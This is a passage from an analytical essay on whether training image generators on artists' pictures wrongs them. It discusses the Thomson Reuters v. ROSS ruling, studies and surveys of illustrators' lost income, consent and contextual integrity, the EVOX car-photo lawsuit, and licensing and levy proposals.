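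The U.S. Copyright Office had already accepted the idea of dilution in its report of May 2025, though it admitted that this was "uncharted territory". For example, it said that if thousands of generated romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones that the model trained on. The Office also said that people keep imperfect impressions of works, filtered through their own memories and personalities, whereas training uses perfect copies that software can analyse almost instantly. It connected this difference in learning to the speed and scale of what the model can then create.

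The first U.S. appeals court to rule on AI training did not rely on a large volume of output in reaching its decision. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), an opinion by Judge Montgomery-Reeves, concerns a start-up that built a search engine for lawyers. Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database, adds short summaries called headnotes to court judgments. ROSS hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, graded by how well they answered it. The contractor based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes. ROSS's software learned from the memos which passages answer which questions. It generated no new text and showed users only passages from the judgments, which anyone may copy.

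Montgomery-Reeves called this "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had used Thomson Reuters's material for a very similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with the company. It advertised its product against Westlaw, and some law firms switched to ROSS. The court upheld the ruling that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use.

*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that ROSS defended its copying by saying it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. (That would be about 22,000, ten times as many as the ruling covered.) The court replied that each headnote is a complete work, and that ROSS had taken more than it needed, because it could have written its questions from some ten million freely available judgments. ROSS had used the headnotes because this was easier, and the court wrote that "ease is not a justification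 for copying."

The ROSS ruling suggests that using a rival's work to build a replacement for it can be unfair even on a small scale. Applied to pictures, that reasoning would count most heavily against someone who fine-tunes a model on a few dozen works by one illustrator to sell substitutes for them (case 4). It would count less against a company that trains on a billion pictures, most of which are holiday snaps and product photographs that no generator is meant to replace.

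None of this settles the moral question, and the legal question is also still open. The District of Delaware judge largely refused to rule against ROSS in 2023, then did so after studying the material again. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the appeal ruling a "disservice to fair use". Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect other courts to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately in pending AI cases. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, has told the New York court hearing the cases against OpenAI that AI companies are wrong to rely on either *Bartz* or *Kadrey*.

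### Weavers, photographers and customers

Shoemaker's main reply to artists who fear for their income is that power looms displaced weavers too. If it were wrong to replace workers with machines, warehouses would have to give up forklifts, and hardly anyone could buy anything with a clear conscience. Photography is a closer case because it took work from artists. *AI Art is Theft* recounts that Baudelaire called photography "art's most mortal enemy" in 1859. Photographs did largely replace painted portraits, but few people now think that photographers wronged the painters.

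Goetze answers that people used to defend automation by saying that it took over dull, dirty and dangerous work, whereas making art is part of a good life. That is a reason to regret this change more. But artists who lose their clients can still paint for its own sake, as many people still weave. Some weavers were no doubt proud of their skill too, and it is hard to see why society should protect only the workers who enjoyed their jobs.

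A better answer is that image generators are built from artists' own work, whereas looms weren't built from weavers' cloth or cameras from paintings. If a mill owner secretly filmed a weaver's hands for a month, built a machine from the recording and then dismissed the weaver, most people would think this worse than buying a machine from a catalogue. The weaver loses the same job either way, but in the first case the owner has used the weaver's own skill to replace them.

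Now suppose the owner films a thousand weavers for a few seconds each and dismisses them all. No single weaver's footage was worth anything, and the machine would have worked without it. But the owner still relied on the thousand weavers to replace them. It would be strange if the owner could escape the complaint by spreading the filming across more weavers. The weavers can still complain together that the owner built the machine from their work, even though no one weaver can make that complaint alone.

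This is the best argument that a total can wrong artists when no single use does. It applies only if the developer trains on many pictures, because otherwise it wouldn't depend on artists as a group, and if the model produces many pictures, because otherwise it wouldn't displace them. The student meets neither condition. Nor does a hobbyist who makes three birthday cards, even with a model trained on a billion pictures, though the company that supplied the model may meet both.

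The argument gives no grounds for complaint to the many people whose pictures were in the training set but who never sold any. A developer could also avoid the charge by training only on pictures whose owners had agreed, and illustrators who had refused might then lose just as much work. They would be like the weavers who faced ordinary power looms. Society might owe them help, as Shoemaker thinks, but the developer wouldn't have used their own work against them.

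People who want pictures also gain. Shoemaker argues that if generated pictures are good substitutes and much cheaper to make, buyers will gain more than artists lose. Suppose a café owner would pay an illustrator $200 for a mural design, but a generator can make one for $1. The café owner saves $199 by switching. If the illustrator can earn $150 in the same time by doing something else, they lose only $50, so the two of them are $149 better off in total. Many other people who could never have spent $200 also get pictures they like. Ogbogu Kalu was in a similar position with his planned comic books. Goetze's account of who gains leaves such people out.

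The result depends on that other work, though. If the illustrator has no other way to use those hours, the illustrator loses the full $200, and the café owner's saving comes almost entirely at the illustrator's expense. Even when buyers gain more than artists lose, they don't usually share the gain with the person who lost the job. When buyers gain a lot, they or the developers who charge them could compensate artists and still come out ahead, so a large gain doesn't justify leaving artists to bear the loss alone.

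## What image generators have done to artists' work and income

Image generators have taken paid work from some artists, but nobody has shown that they have lowered artists' incomes overall. The best studies compare artists heavily exposed to generators with people less exposed, and most find that job postings, sales or uploads fell by 10% to 30% on particular websites. Their data mostly end in 2023 or 2024, before ChatGPT's image tool came out in March 2025, so evidence about the present comes mainly from surveys, which are less reliable. The size of these losses matters to anyone who thinks that many uses of artists' images can together wrong them even if no single use does. Their cause also matters, because generators trained only on licensed images might have taken just as much work from the same artists.

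### Fewer jobs and fewer sales

Clients might have ordered less design work after 2022 even without image generators, so economists compare it with work that generators could hardly do at the time. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) did this using 1.4 million job postings from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large global freelancing platform. It compared graphic design and 3D modelling with "manual-intensive" jobs such as video editing and office administration. After the first popular image generators came out in 2022, postings for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% relative to the manual-intensive jobs.

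Because the drop is relative, the result would be about the same if postings for image work had fallen by 10% while the others rose by 8%. The comparison also can't rule out a separate slump in image work. The Decoder mentions the crisis in the games industry, which would have hurt 3D artists much more than office administrators. The researchers counted postings, so we don't know how much less freelancers earned, or whether illustrators lost more or less than logo designers.

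Goldberg and Lam (2025) used a better comparison group in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*. They studied a large marketplace for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license for adverts and articles. In December 2022, the marketplace announced that it would let people sell generated pictures if they labelled them, but it kept those pictures out of searches for brands such as Starbucks, mainly for copyright reasons. The researchers treated each of 1,841 search terms as a small market. They compared ordinary terms such as "tennis ball" with 395 brand names, where sellers used the same website and faced the same economy but didn't compete with generated pictures.

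The newest figures come from an abstract for a talk, the Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026). They measure the change in ordinary markets relative to brand-name ones.

| | All pictures | Pictures made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

If an ordinary market had 100 sales before, these figures imply 182 afterwards, 72 of pictures made without AI and 110 of generated ones. So about a quarter of the sales of generated pictures replaced other sales, and the rest were extra. This split is rough because the percentages come from separate estimates.

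The study also has limits that affect how to interpret the losses. An artist who switched to selling generated pictures counts as one fewer artist working without AI, though they may be earning more. The researchers could see only whether a picture had ever sold, not how often. The marketplace charges the same for almost every picture, so the researchers couldn't test whether competition from generators pushes prices down, as it might for commissions. In the 2025 version, production without AI had already fallen by about 14% in the six months between the announcement and the arrival of generated pictures. Some sellers apparently left in anticipation or protest, before losing any sales to generated pictures there.

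Buyers got more choice, but it isn't clear how much more. In 2025, Goldberg and Lam reported that generated pictures increased variety. In the 2026 abstract, they report that these pictures are heavily concentrated in a few kinds, which may limit their value, and that artists working without AI have moved into niches. AI may displace artists there too, since they found in the 2025 version that production in the smallest markets shifted almost completely to AI.

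### Losing an audience

Many illustrators first build an audience online and then sell subscriptions, books or commissions to it. Generators can hurt them by drawing that audience away, even if no client replaces a commission with a generated image. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examines this effect on Pixiv, the largest website for anime and manga art. NovelAI, an anime generator based on Stable Diffusion, launched on 3 October 2022. By November, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, but only 4% of new comics were, because the generator couldn't keep a character's hair and clothes the same from panel to panel.

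The researchers therefore compared illustrators with comic artists, using everyone who had posted before the launch and following them until March 2023. Illustrators' monthly uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. The drop was 14.3% for those who linked most of their posts to shops or paid subscriptions, and about 15% for the most prolific 1%. The least prolific half posted about 7% more, perhaps because some of them used AI for sketches or details.

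Bookmarks, which viewers use to save pictures to their own collections, fell by about 30% per illustration made without AI. Illustrators who were already on the site posted about 1.6 pictures a month, while newcomers who used AI posted about 15. Bookmarks fell more where there were more generated pictures. For example, two franchises might each have had 100 new illustrations a month before the launch, after which one gained 50 generated pictures a month and the other gained ten. After allowing for the trend in comics, the researchers estimate that illustrations in the first would end up with almost 40% fewer bookmarks than those in the second.

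Bookmarks don't measure income, and most people on Pixiv are hobbyists. Only 2.3% of the illustrators had commercial links on most of the work they posted. The comparison with comics would also exaggerate the loss if some viewers moved to comics from illustrations, because their bookmarks would have moved too. But the pattern across franchises is hard to explain by the idea of AI demoralising illustrators alone, since viewers make the bookmarks.

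### Artists' earnings as a whole

A website can lose sales while its artists find work elsewhere, so we also need figures on total earnings. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) used U.S. government surveys from 2017 to 2024 to compare artistic occupations that were more and less exposed to AI. It found little sign that artists in the more exposed occupations earned less through 2023, and some estimates were slightly positive. Employment in those occupations may have grown more slowly in 2023.

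This is reassuring about artists in general but provides little evidence about illustrators. Makridis measured exposure by how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with. By that measure, a scriptwriter would presumably be more exposed than someone who paints book covers. Averages can also hide a loss to a small group, and data on artists' earnings no longer include people who have given up art.

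### What illustrators report

The most recent large survey of illustrators is by the Association of Illustrators, a British trade body. In 2026, 46% of 549 illustrators said they had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32% in 2025, according to the Chinese newspaper 新京报 (*AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会*, 2026). More than half said their income from illustration had fallen over the past year, and 22% said it had fallen by more than half. Among those who knew they had lost work to AI and could say how much money they had lost, over half had lost at least £2,500 in a year and almost a quarter had lost at least £10,000.

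The survey also found that some 31% of the illustrators had faced pressure to lower their fees, and 27% had been given shorter deadlines. Clients had sent 62% of them generated pictures as part of a brief, and had asked 36% to copy, alter or redraw one, so generators also create some work for illustrators. Corrêa de Brito (2026) notes in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* that comic artists got such requests too.

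We can't assume that 46% of all British illustrators have lost work, because the respondents chose to take part. The Association of Illustrators opened its invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, by mentioning reduced fees, style imitation and unauthorised use, and explained that the answers would help inform decision-makers. An illustrator who had lost a job to AI had more reason to respond than one who hadn't. If those who had lost work were two and a half times as likely to respond, a true figure of 25% would appear in the survey as about 45%.

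The question was whether someone had ever lost work this way, so an illustrator who had lost one job out of fifty counts the same as one who had lost forty. Illustrators also may not know why they lost work, because clients don't always explain why they stopped calling. The wording of a survey of 689 British cartoonists allowed for this, and 36% answered that they "believe or know" they had lost work or income to generative AI, The Daily Cartoonist reports. In its own report, the Association warns against blaming AI for everything, because illustrators also face a weak economy and years of shrinking creative budgets. An international survey of 1,500 illustrators, described in The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025), found that income growth was slowing, which could have any of these causes.

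Photographers' income can rise overall even as many of them lose work. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that in a survey of the British Association of Photographers, 58% of respondents had lost work to generative AI, yet respondents' income had risen by 10% in a year. About 600 of some 3,000 members answered. Based on the survey alone, the share of all members who had lost work could be anywhere from about 12%, if none of the others had, to about 92%, if all of them had.

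These surveys show that the losses are real and not confined to a few well-known artists. About 250 illustrators in the 2026 survey reported losing work because a client used AI, and it is very unlikely that they were all mistaken. The surveys are much weaker evidence of how common such losses are or how fast they are growing.

### Who has gained

Some artists earn more because of generators. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) studied a Chinese platform where people commission pictures from artists, after the sudden leak of an advanced image generator made anime-style pictures much cheaper to produce than other kinds. Orders for anime-style pictures rose relative to other genres, and so did total revenue. Most of the growth came from individuals ordering pictures for themselves rather than from businesses, and most of the benefit went to artists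 who were already on the platform.

These customers got pictures they would otherwise have gone without, and artists got paid for making them. But at the time of the leak, using a generator well still took some skill, so customers had a reason to pay someone who had it. Now that anyone can type a request into ChatGPT, many of them may not need an artist. They would still get their pictures, but artists would lose that income.

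Adobe, which sells design software and its own image generator, also reports gains. Its *How AI is redistributing creative work* (2026) reports that U.S. job postings for creative work rose over six months, and that AI is shifting this work more than replacing it. Adobe had no comparison group, and creative jobs include many besides illustration. In Adobe's *How creatives are thinking about AI* (2026), 41% of creative workers, the largest group, were open to AI but not fully convinced. Of these, 86% said it had been positive for their work overall. Adobe has an interest in that answer, but there is no reason to doubt that many designers save time when they extend a background or try out a layout.

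Image generators often benefit different artists from the ones they harm. On the art-sharing site Pixiv, fewer than one in 200 established illustrators switched to working mainly with AI, and newcomers posted nearly 90% of the AI-generated pictures.

### Would a licensed generator have done less harm?

In a statement quoted in Creative Boom's *Brave New World?*, Rachel Hill, who heads the Association of Illustrators, complains of "creators pushed into competition with systems built on their own intellectual property". She objects both to the competition and to how developers built the systems. To see which of the two accounts for artists' lost income, we can ask what would have happened if every developer had used only licensed pictures.

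Adobe's generator, Firefly, comes closest to a real example. Adobe launched it in March 2023 and said it had trained the first version on pictures from its own marketplace, Adobe Stock, along with openly licensed pictures and others whose copyright had expired. Adobe paid contributors a bonus based on how many pictures they had on the site and how often customers had licensed them, not on how much each picture had influenced the generator.

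Adobe had a licence to train Firefly on contributors' pictures, but many contributors objected, and most people wouldn't say they had freely agreed. They had uploaded their pictures to sell them to customers, often years before image generators existed, and Adobe relied on the terms they had accepted then. *A Deep-Research Guidebook for Visual Creatives* reports that contributors can't opt out of training and that some protested in October 2024. They also had to compete with Firefly's images. Firefly's training was indirectly linked to scraping too. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5% of its training pictures were AI-generated, some with Midjourney.

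No study seems to have measured whether Firefly takes more or less work from artists than a generator trained on scraped pictures. Goldberg and Lam's data can't show this, because sellers on the marketplace they studied could use any generator. We have to judge from the kind of work that artists lost.

For stock images and much routine design, artists would probably have lost about as much to generators trained only on licensed pictures as to those trained on scraped ones. Someone who searches a stock marketplace for a tennis ball in flight wants a clear, usable picture and rarely cares who made it. A developer can train a model to produce such pictures from licensed stock photographs, which show the same kinds of subjects. CommonCanvas, the model trained on openly licensed pictures, roughly matched Stable Diffusion 2, so scraping wasn't necessary to reach that level. A licensed generator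 can also produce enormous numbers of pictures. Adobe reported in April 2025 that people had used Firefly to make more than 22 billion items, though many were edits to existing pictures.

Weak evidence from the marketplace suggests that permission makes some difference. Sellers need a signed release from anyone recognisable in their pictures. In the 2025 version of the study, production without AI fell by about 17% in markets for pictures of people and by about 23% in other markets. Goldberg and Lam suspect that the release requirement helped photographers stand out. But generators were also bad at drawing hands in 2023, which might explain the gap.

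Fan art is different, because people who want a picture of a Pokémon character won't accept a generic creature instead. A developer without a licence from the character's owner would have to leave pictures of the character out of the training data. Kim and colleagues list strict copyright enforcement by companies such as Disney among the reasons why some franchises had fewer generated pictures. Illustrators lost fewer bookmarks in those franchises, so part of the harm on Pixiv depended on unlicensed training. But nearly three-quarters of the illustrators' own pictures were based on other people's characters or stories, which makes it awkward for them to complain.

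Imitation by name is the other case where taking pictures without permission matters. If an illustrator has never uploaded anything to Adobe Stock, typing their name into Firefly should produce a much weaker imitation than typing it into a generator whose developer scraped several hundred of their pictures. But other people can upload imitations to Adobe Stock. In 2024, the estate of the photographer Ansel Adams complained that Adobe Stock was selling generated pictures advertised as in his style, and Adobe removed them. Firefly also accepts a reference picture and asks users to confirm that they have the right to use it, but a client can ignore the question.

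None of the studies measured how much income artists lose because people imitate them by name. It may be a lot for someone like Greg Rutkowski and nothing for most stock photographers. A survey that asked illustrators whether the clients they lost had wanted their particular style, or just any picture, would help to separate income lost to imitation from income lost because generators can supply a usable picture.

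The Marketing Science Institute's *Is GenAI Content Creation Fair Use?*, a summary of Goldberg and Lam's work, argues that paying for training pictures might also reduce the number of generated pictures by making them more expensive. The effect depends on how developers pay. If a company spends $100 million a year on licences and its users make 10 billion pictures, the licences add one cent per picture, which would lead hardly anyone to hire an illustrator for $200 instead. Requiring permission first might have had a larger effect by delaying the whole technology. Adobe launched Firefly only about seven months after Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, but it already owned a huge library, and other companies would have needed time to build one.

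Apart from creating competition, unlicensed training can also discourage artists from showing their work online. Kim and colleagues cite research by Peukert and others which found that photographers uploaded fewer pictures after a website made their work available for AI training. PetaPixel reports that the number of pictures publicly visible on British photographers' websites fell by 46%, which their association attributes mostly to fear of scraping. A photographer who hides a portfolio may lose potential clients. Licensed training could prevent that loss if photographers trusted companies to respect a refusal.

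The evidence suggests that artists have lost income mainly because of the volume of generated pictures. Generators have reduced sales of ordinary pictures that a model trained on licensed images could also supply, and illustrators on Pixiv lost more of their audience where there were more generated pictures. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a simulated market, though a simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions. It proposes taxing the volume of generated pictures instead of regulating training data. Unlicensed training adds to the loss for artists whom people imitate by name, for fan artists, and for photographers who hide their work. A stock photographer whose pictures Adobe used under licence can lose the same sale as one whose pictures were scraped, and the only difference in their income is the bonus the licensed photographer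 receives.

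## Asking and paying millions of owners

Artists would probably have lost much of the same work to a generator trained only on licensed pictures, so the case for asking owners first must rest mainly on the idea that people should be able to decide what others do with their pictures. But the student never asked the harbour artist for permission, and hardly anyone thinks the student should have. Someone who thinks developers must ask needs to explain why they differ from the student.

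### What artists expected when they shared their work

Goetze argues in *AI Art is Theft* that artists share their work on the understanding that other artists will study it and take ideas from it, which they generally think is good. Until recently, most of them didn't know that anyone was also collecting it to train models. A student therefore doesn't need to ask before learning from a picture, but a developer who trains a model on it goes beyond that understanding. Goetze compares this with Facebook, where people post personal details to connect with friends and the company uses them to target adverts.

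Goetze is partly replying to the legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Jessica Litman, who think strict copyright stifles creativity online. Goetze can accept that artists should borrow freely from one another and still hold that developers must ask permission.

In *Big Data Justice*, Spiekermann, Slavny and colleagues (2021) reject the view that public data must be free because copying doesn't use it up. One of their reasons is that the people who supplied the data could not have anticipated that it would train AI systems. Goetze also draws on their point that we normally can't take other people's information without permission. Secretly copying someone's notes, for example, is wrong even if the copier puts them to good use.

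Secret notes are a poor comparison for a picture that its maker has shown to the whole world. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, offers a theory that also covers what people do in public. In this theory, each setting has its own norms about who may pass what information to whom, and breaking them can wrong someone even if the information was never secret. In an example from Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, many patients wouldn't mind their doctor sharing their records with another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold them to a marketing company. The records are the same in both cases, but the recipient and purpose differ, as they do when a developer's software rather than a student downloads the harbour picture.

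But Nissenbaum was writing about personal information, and the harbour picture reveals nothing private about the artist. An insurer could use medical records against the patient, which explains what is wrong with selling them without appealing to norms. Goetze needs to identify a comparable interest for artists, because otherwise the understanding is only a habit.

### Whether those expectations bind anyone

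An unexpected use isn't always wrong. Few people who put pictures online in the mid-1990s expected search engines to copy them and show small versions in the results. Most owners now accept this, mainly because it brings them viewers. An owner's expectations can also be unreasonable. If the harbour artist had posted the picture expecting that nobody else would use flat blue planes, the student could ignore that expectation.

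Nissenbaum presumes in favor of existing norms, but a new practice can overcome that presumption if it serves the purposes of the setting better. Artists share pictures to be seen, to find work and to contribute to what others make. Generators help many people make pictures, but they rarely bring the artist viewers and sometimes take work away from the artist. So the presumption seems to hold for working illustrators, but it is weaker for someone who posted holiday photographs without hoping to gain anything from them.

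Suppose a storyteller performs in a public library, where anyone can listen, and parents later retell the stories to their children. If a toy company records the performances to develop a talking doll, the storyteller still has the stories, but can fairly object that the invitation was to listen, not to develop a product. This example supports Goetze's argument without assuming that the stories were secret or that the company used anything up.

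Goetze's argument works only if artists' expectations are what they can fairly demand of others, rather than what they predict. Nearly every professional artist has probably known since 2022 that developers train on pictures from the web. If expectations were only predictions, developers could have gained permission by scraping until everyone expected it. But someone who expects to lose a wallet in a station known for pickpockets doesn't agree to the theft. What artists can fairly demand doesn't change just because people ignore it.

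Even today, posting a picture online is weak evidence that the artist consents to its use in training. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) criticises telling people about data collection and treating their continued use of a website as agreement, because this assumes that they can understand everything relevant to the choice. An artist can't know which models a picture will help to train, or what people will do with them. According to Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the standard open licences, creators often feel that they must either share without restriction or close off access. An illustrator who needs clients can hardly close off access to a portfolio. Posting would be better evidence of consent if artists had an easy and effective way to refuse.

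### Too many people to ask

If developers ought to ask before training on people's images, then a developer who doesn't ask wrongs more people by using a larger training set. Similarly, an employer who opens the whole staff's letters wrongs more people than one who opens a single employee's letter. Opening one letter is already wrong, and opening the others doesn't make the wrong to that employee any greater.

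The number of owners may also be an excuse for not asking them. In an essay against licensing requirements, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that there is "no feasible way to identify all of those rightsholders", let alone make a deal with each. If 100 million people own the pictures in a training set, and finding and asking each one takes five minutes, the work would take about 8.3 million hours, or more than 4,000 people working full time for a year. Many owners would also be impossible to find, because a picture on a forum comes with the forum's address, not the photographer's.

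An article on the copyright blog Copyhype (2025) replies to a similar argument by Michael Carrier and Derek Slater. It objects that companies want an exemption because permission would be hard to get "at the scale they want, on the timeline they prefer". The companies also mostly didn't try to get it. Meta began seeking licences for books but gave up after learning that most of the books it wanted were on a pirate website. Publishers are much easier to find than the owners of web pictures, so this doesn't show that developers of image generators could have asked everyone. But a developer who can't get permission can usually do without the picture. The difficulty of asking doesn't excuse using it anyway, just as a landlord with ten thousand flats must still give notice before entering them, even if writing to all the tenants takes a long time.

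The difficulty of getting consent is sometimes a reason to go without it. U.S. rules on research with human subjects let an ethics board waive consent if, among other conditions, the study carries no more than minimal risk and the researchers couldn't practicably do it without the waiver. By that standard, a historian could probably scrape a million pictures to study changing fashions in colour. A commercial generator is harder to justify on both conditions, because illustrators have lost work to such tools and developers could train on openly licensed pictures instead.

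Someone who adapts a generator to the harbour picture or to a few dozen works by one artist can't use this excuse either. Ogbogu Kalu, for example, could have written to Hollie Mengert and the companies that owned some of her pictures. So a developer who trains on hundreds of millions of pictures has a better excuse for not asking than Kalu had, but is accountable to many more people.

EFF also argues that a licensing requirement would help companies that already own large libraries or can afford deals, and shut out the rest. Getty Images, for example, introduced its own generator shortly after suing Stability AI. ROSS, the legal search start-up, tried to license Westlaw's summaries before it was sued, but Westlaw refused. EFF also doubts that the money would reach artists, since record labels have often failed to pass on what streaming services paid them. It quotes Cory Doctorow's comparison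 with helping a bullied child by "giving them more lunch money for the bully to take". EFF continues to support AI companies in court, and in August 2026 it filed *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* on the defendants' side in a case about language models.

Copyhype points out that large companies have an advantage even without licensing, because collecting and cleaning data is expensive. Anthropic reported spending tens of millions of dollars scanning books. Whether licence fees would reach artists depends on who owns the pictures. An illustrator who has kept the copyright in a portfolio could collect the fee directly, but Disney would collect it for the pictures Mengert drew for the company.

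These effects matter a great deal in deciding whether to create a new right to refuse. But if artists already have that right, harm to competition is a reason to help small developers in some other way rather than to ignore an artist's refusal.

### 104,000 photographs of cars

A lawsuit over car photographs shows how someone can agree to one use of a picture and not to another. According to EVOX Productions' *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026), the company has photographed nearly every car model sold in the United States since 2000. It licenses the pictures to dealers and websites such as Kelley Blue Book, which may display them but may not pass that permission on to others. EVOX searched LAION's set of English image-text pairs and found links to at least 103,957 of its photographs, all on other companies' websites. In July 2026, it sued Stability AI, Runway, DeviantArt and Hugging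 Face, a platform where people share models and data.

According to the complaint, EVOX had refused in most of the ways open to it. Its terms of service forbade scraping. Since launching its public site in 2012, it had also used robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website automated programs should stay out of. But robots.txt covers only the website it is on, and the photographs in LAION's set were on other sites. EVOX required its customers to protect the pictures and show its copyright mark on them, and Kelley Blue Book's robots.txt lists a picture folder as off limits. The developers could also have used LAION's watermark scores to leave out marked pictures, according to the complaint. That would have let them respect many refusals without contacting the owners.

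In October, Stability AI asked the court to dismiss the case, as PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports. The company argues that training on the photographs was fair use, that EVOX sued too late, and that EVOX is trying to protect a photographic "look" in its complaint about generated pictures. Runway and DeviantArt make similar arguments and add that they didn't train the model. The court has scheduled a hearing for 11 January 2027. EVOX secured a default against Hugging Face, which didn't answer the complaint, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *EVOX Productions v. Stability AI*.

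The argument about delay matters legally but not morally, and the argument about a "look" concerns only the generated pictures. The fair-use argument does bear on the moral question. If anyone may train on a published picture, EVOX's conditions bind only the dealers who agreed to them, and Stability AI never did. This makes sense if training is like looking, because a photographer can't license a picture for display and forbid visitors to learn from it. But if training needs permission, a dealer's permission to show customers a picture of a car doesn't provide it. The lawsuit therefore shows that an owner can set careful limits on consent, but it doesn't establish whether Stability AI needed that consent.

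The artists' case, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, hasn't settled this either. Fenwick's *Artist's Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward* explains that the judge found that alleging Stability AI had copied billions of pictures for training was enough to state a claim, and left fair use until there was more evidence. PayAuthors reports that in September 2026 the judge extended the schedule for the second time that year. Opening expert reports are due on 8 December 2026, and the hearing on 29 September 2027 will consider, among other things, whether the artists can sue as a class. That would let a few artists represent a very large number of owners who couldn't all be consulted individually.

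### Four ways to arrange permission and payment

Most proposals fall into four groups, which differ mainly in who has to act.

| Arrangement | Who has to act | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | owners who object | owners' time, and checking for refusals | many owners never hear of it, and copies slip through |
| Opt-in | the developer | finding owners and making agreements | pictures with untraceable owners stay out |
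| Levy | the developer pays, and an official body shares out the money | the levy and its administration | owners can't refuse |
| Learnright | the developer buys licences from owners or their agents | licence fees and negotiation | owners of easily replaced pictures may get very little |

An opt-out system treats silence as agreement. It costs developers little and lets them keep pictures whose owners can't be found but probably wouldn't mind. But it leaves the work of opting out to owners, who gain nothing from it, and EVOX's experience suggests that even a determined company can't protect its pictures on other people's sites. Opting out also doesn't affect models that developers have already trained.

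Developers could fix part of this by attaching a refusal to the picture instead of to a web address. *GPIC* (Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues, 2026) used copy-detection software to find near-duplicates among 110 million pictures. A developer could presumably use similar software to find copies of a withdrawn picture on other sites. The artist would then have to object only once, though still through a system they may never have heard of.

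Opt-in best respects owners' refusals, because a picture stays out of the training set unless its owner agrees. How difficult it is depends on how the developer looks for willing owners. Writing to every owner on the web is unworkable, but inviting people to contribute, or using pictures that owners have already released, is much easier.

A levy makes developers pay without requiring them to get permission from each owner. Germany has used levies since the 1960s to compensate copyright owners for home copying, which nobody could police. Spiekermann and colleagues propose a progressive tax on the use of data, partly because free use lets AI companies keep the profits from data that everyone supplied. The tax rate would then depend on the number of pictures. A hobbyist who adapted a model using forty pictures might pay nothing, while a company that used a billion would pay the highest rate.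 Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in shares, so that creators and the rest of the public would own part of the companies.

Payment doesn't satisfy someone who wanted to refuse. *AI Art is Theft* quotes the artist Karla Ortiz, who told the *New York Times*, "That data is my artwork, that's my life." A levy suits people who mainly want a share of the profits, but a small payment probably wouldn't resolve an objection like hers.

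A learnright would give owners an exclusive right to license their work for AI training. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* contrasts it with levies and compulsory licences, and expects markets to share revenue reasonably because AI can learn from so many sources. But having so many sources could also push prices down. If the harbour artist asks for $50, the developer can use another picture of a harbour. The owner of a million car photographs has more bargaining power, and so might a famous illustrator whose name people type into prompts. Most owners could refuse to license their work, but would probably be paid very little if they agreed.

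### What a payment would come to

All the prices and totals in this example are invented. Suppose a developer pays $100 million for a training set of 600 million pictures and divides the money equally:

$100,000,000 ÷ 600,000,000 pictures ≈ $0.17 per picture

An artist with 500 works in the set would get about $83. EVOX would get about $17,000 for its 103,957 photographs, compared with the $54 million it says it has invested in its library. If 100 million people owned six pictures each, each would be owed a dollar, and finding and paying each owner could easily cost more than that.

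Paying only for art would help a little. Ren and colleagues estimated that about 191 million pictures in Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data contained artwork. Dividing the $100 million equally among those pictures would give about 52 cents each, or $262 for an artist with 500 works. To pay that artist $5,000 while paying equally for all 600 million pictures, the developer would need $10 per picture, or $6 billion in total.

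A payment for each training picture can acknowledge that the developer used someone's work, but it can't replace an illustrator's lost income unless the total payout is enormous. It also doesn't depend on how often people use the model, so an artist whose name nobody types gets the same amount per picture as one whom thousands imitate every day.

Payment by use would shift money to the artists whom users imitate, for as long as the imitation continued. If the developer paid five cents whenever a user asked for a living artist by name, an artist named in a million requests would get $50,000 and one named in ten requests would get 50 cents. But this scheme would pay nothing to the many artists whose pictures helped the model learn how shadows or brushstrokes look in general, because nobody can reliably measure those contributions in a commercial generator.

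Users could also avoid the fee by describing a style without naming the artist, and a developer can't count requests to a model that people run on their own computers. Charging might be easier when someone uploads an artist's picture as a reference, but only if the software can identify whose picture it is. Artists who object to imitation still couldn't stop it, although they would be paid more as it increased.

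### Doing without unlicensed pictures

The argument that nobody could ask so many owners is much weaker if developers didn't need most of the pictures they used. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 apparently didn't. *CommonCanvas* (Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained only on openly licensed pictures, which roughly matched Stable Diffusion 2 when people judged the two models' output. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that includes this work, explains that there were relatively few openly licensed pictures and that most lacked the captions a generator learns from. The researchers had a captioning model write new captions, and found that they could train on far less data than LAION supplies without losing quality.

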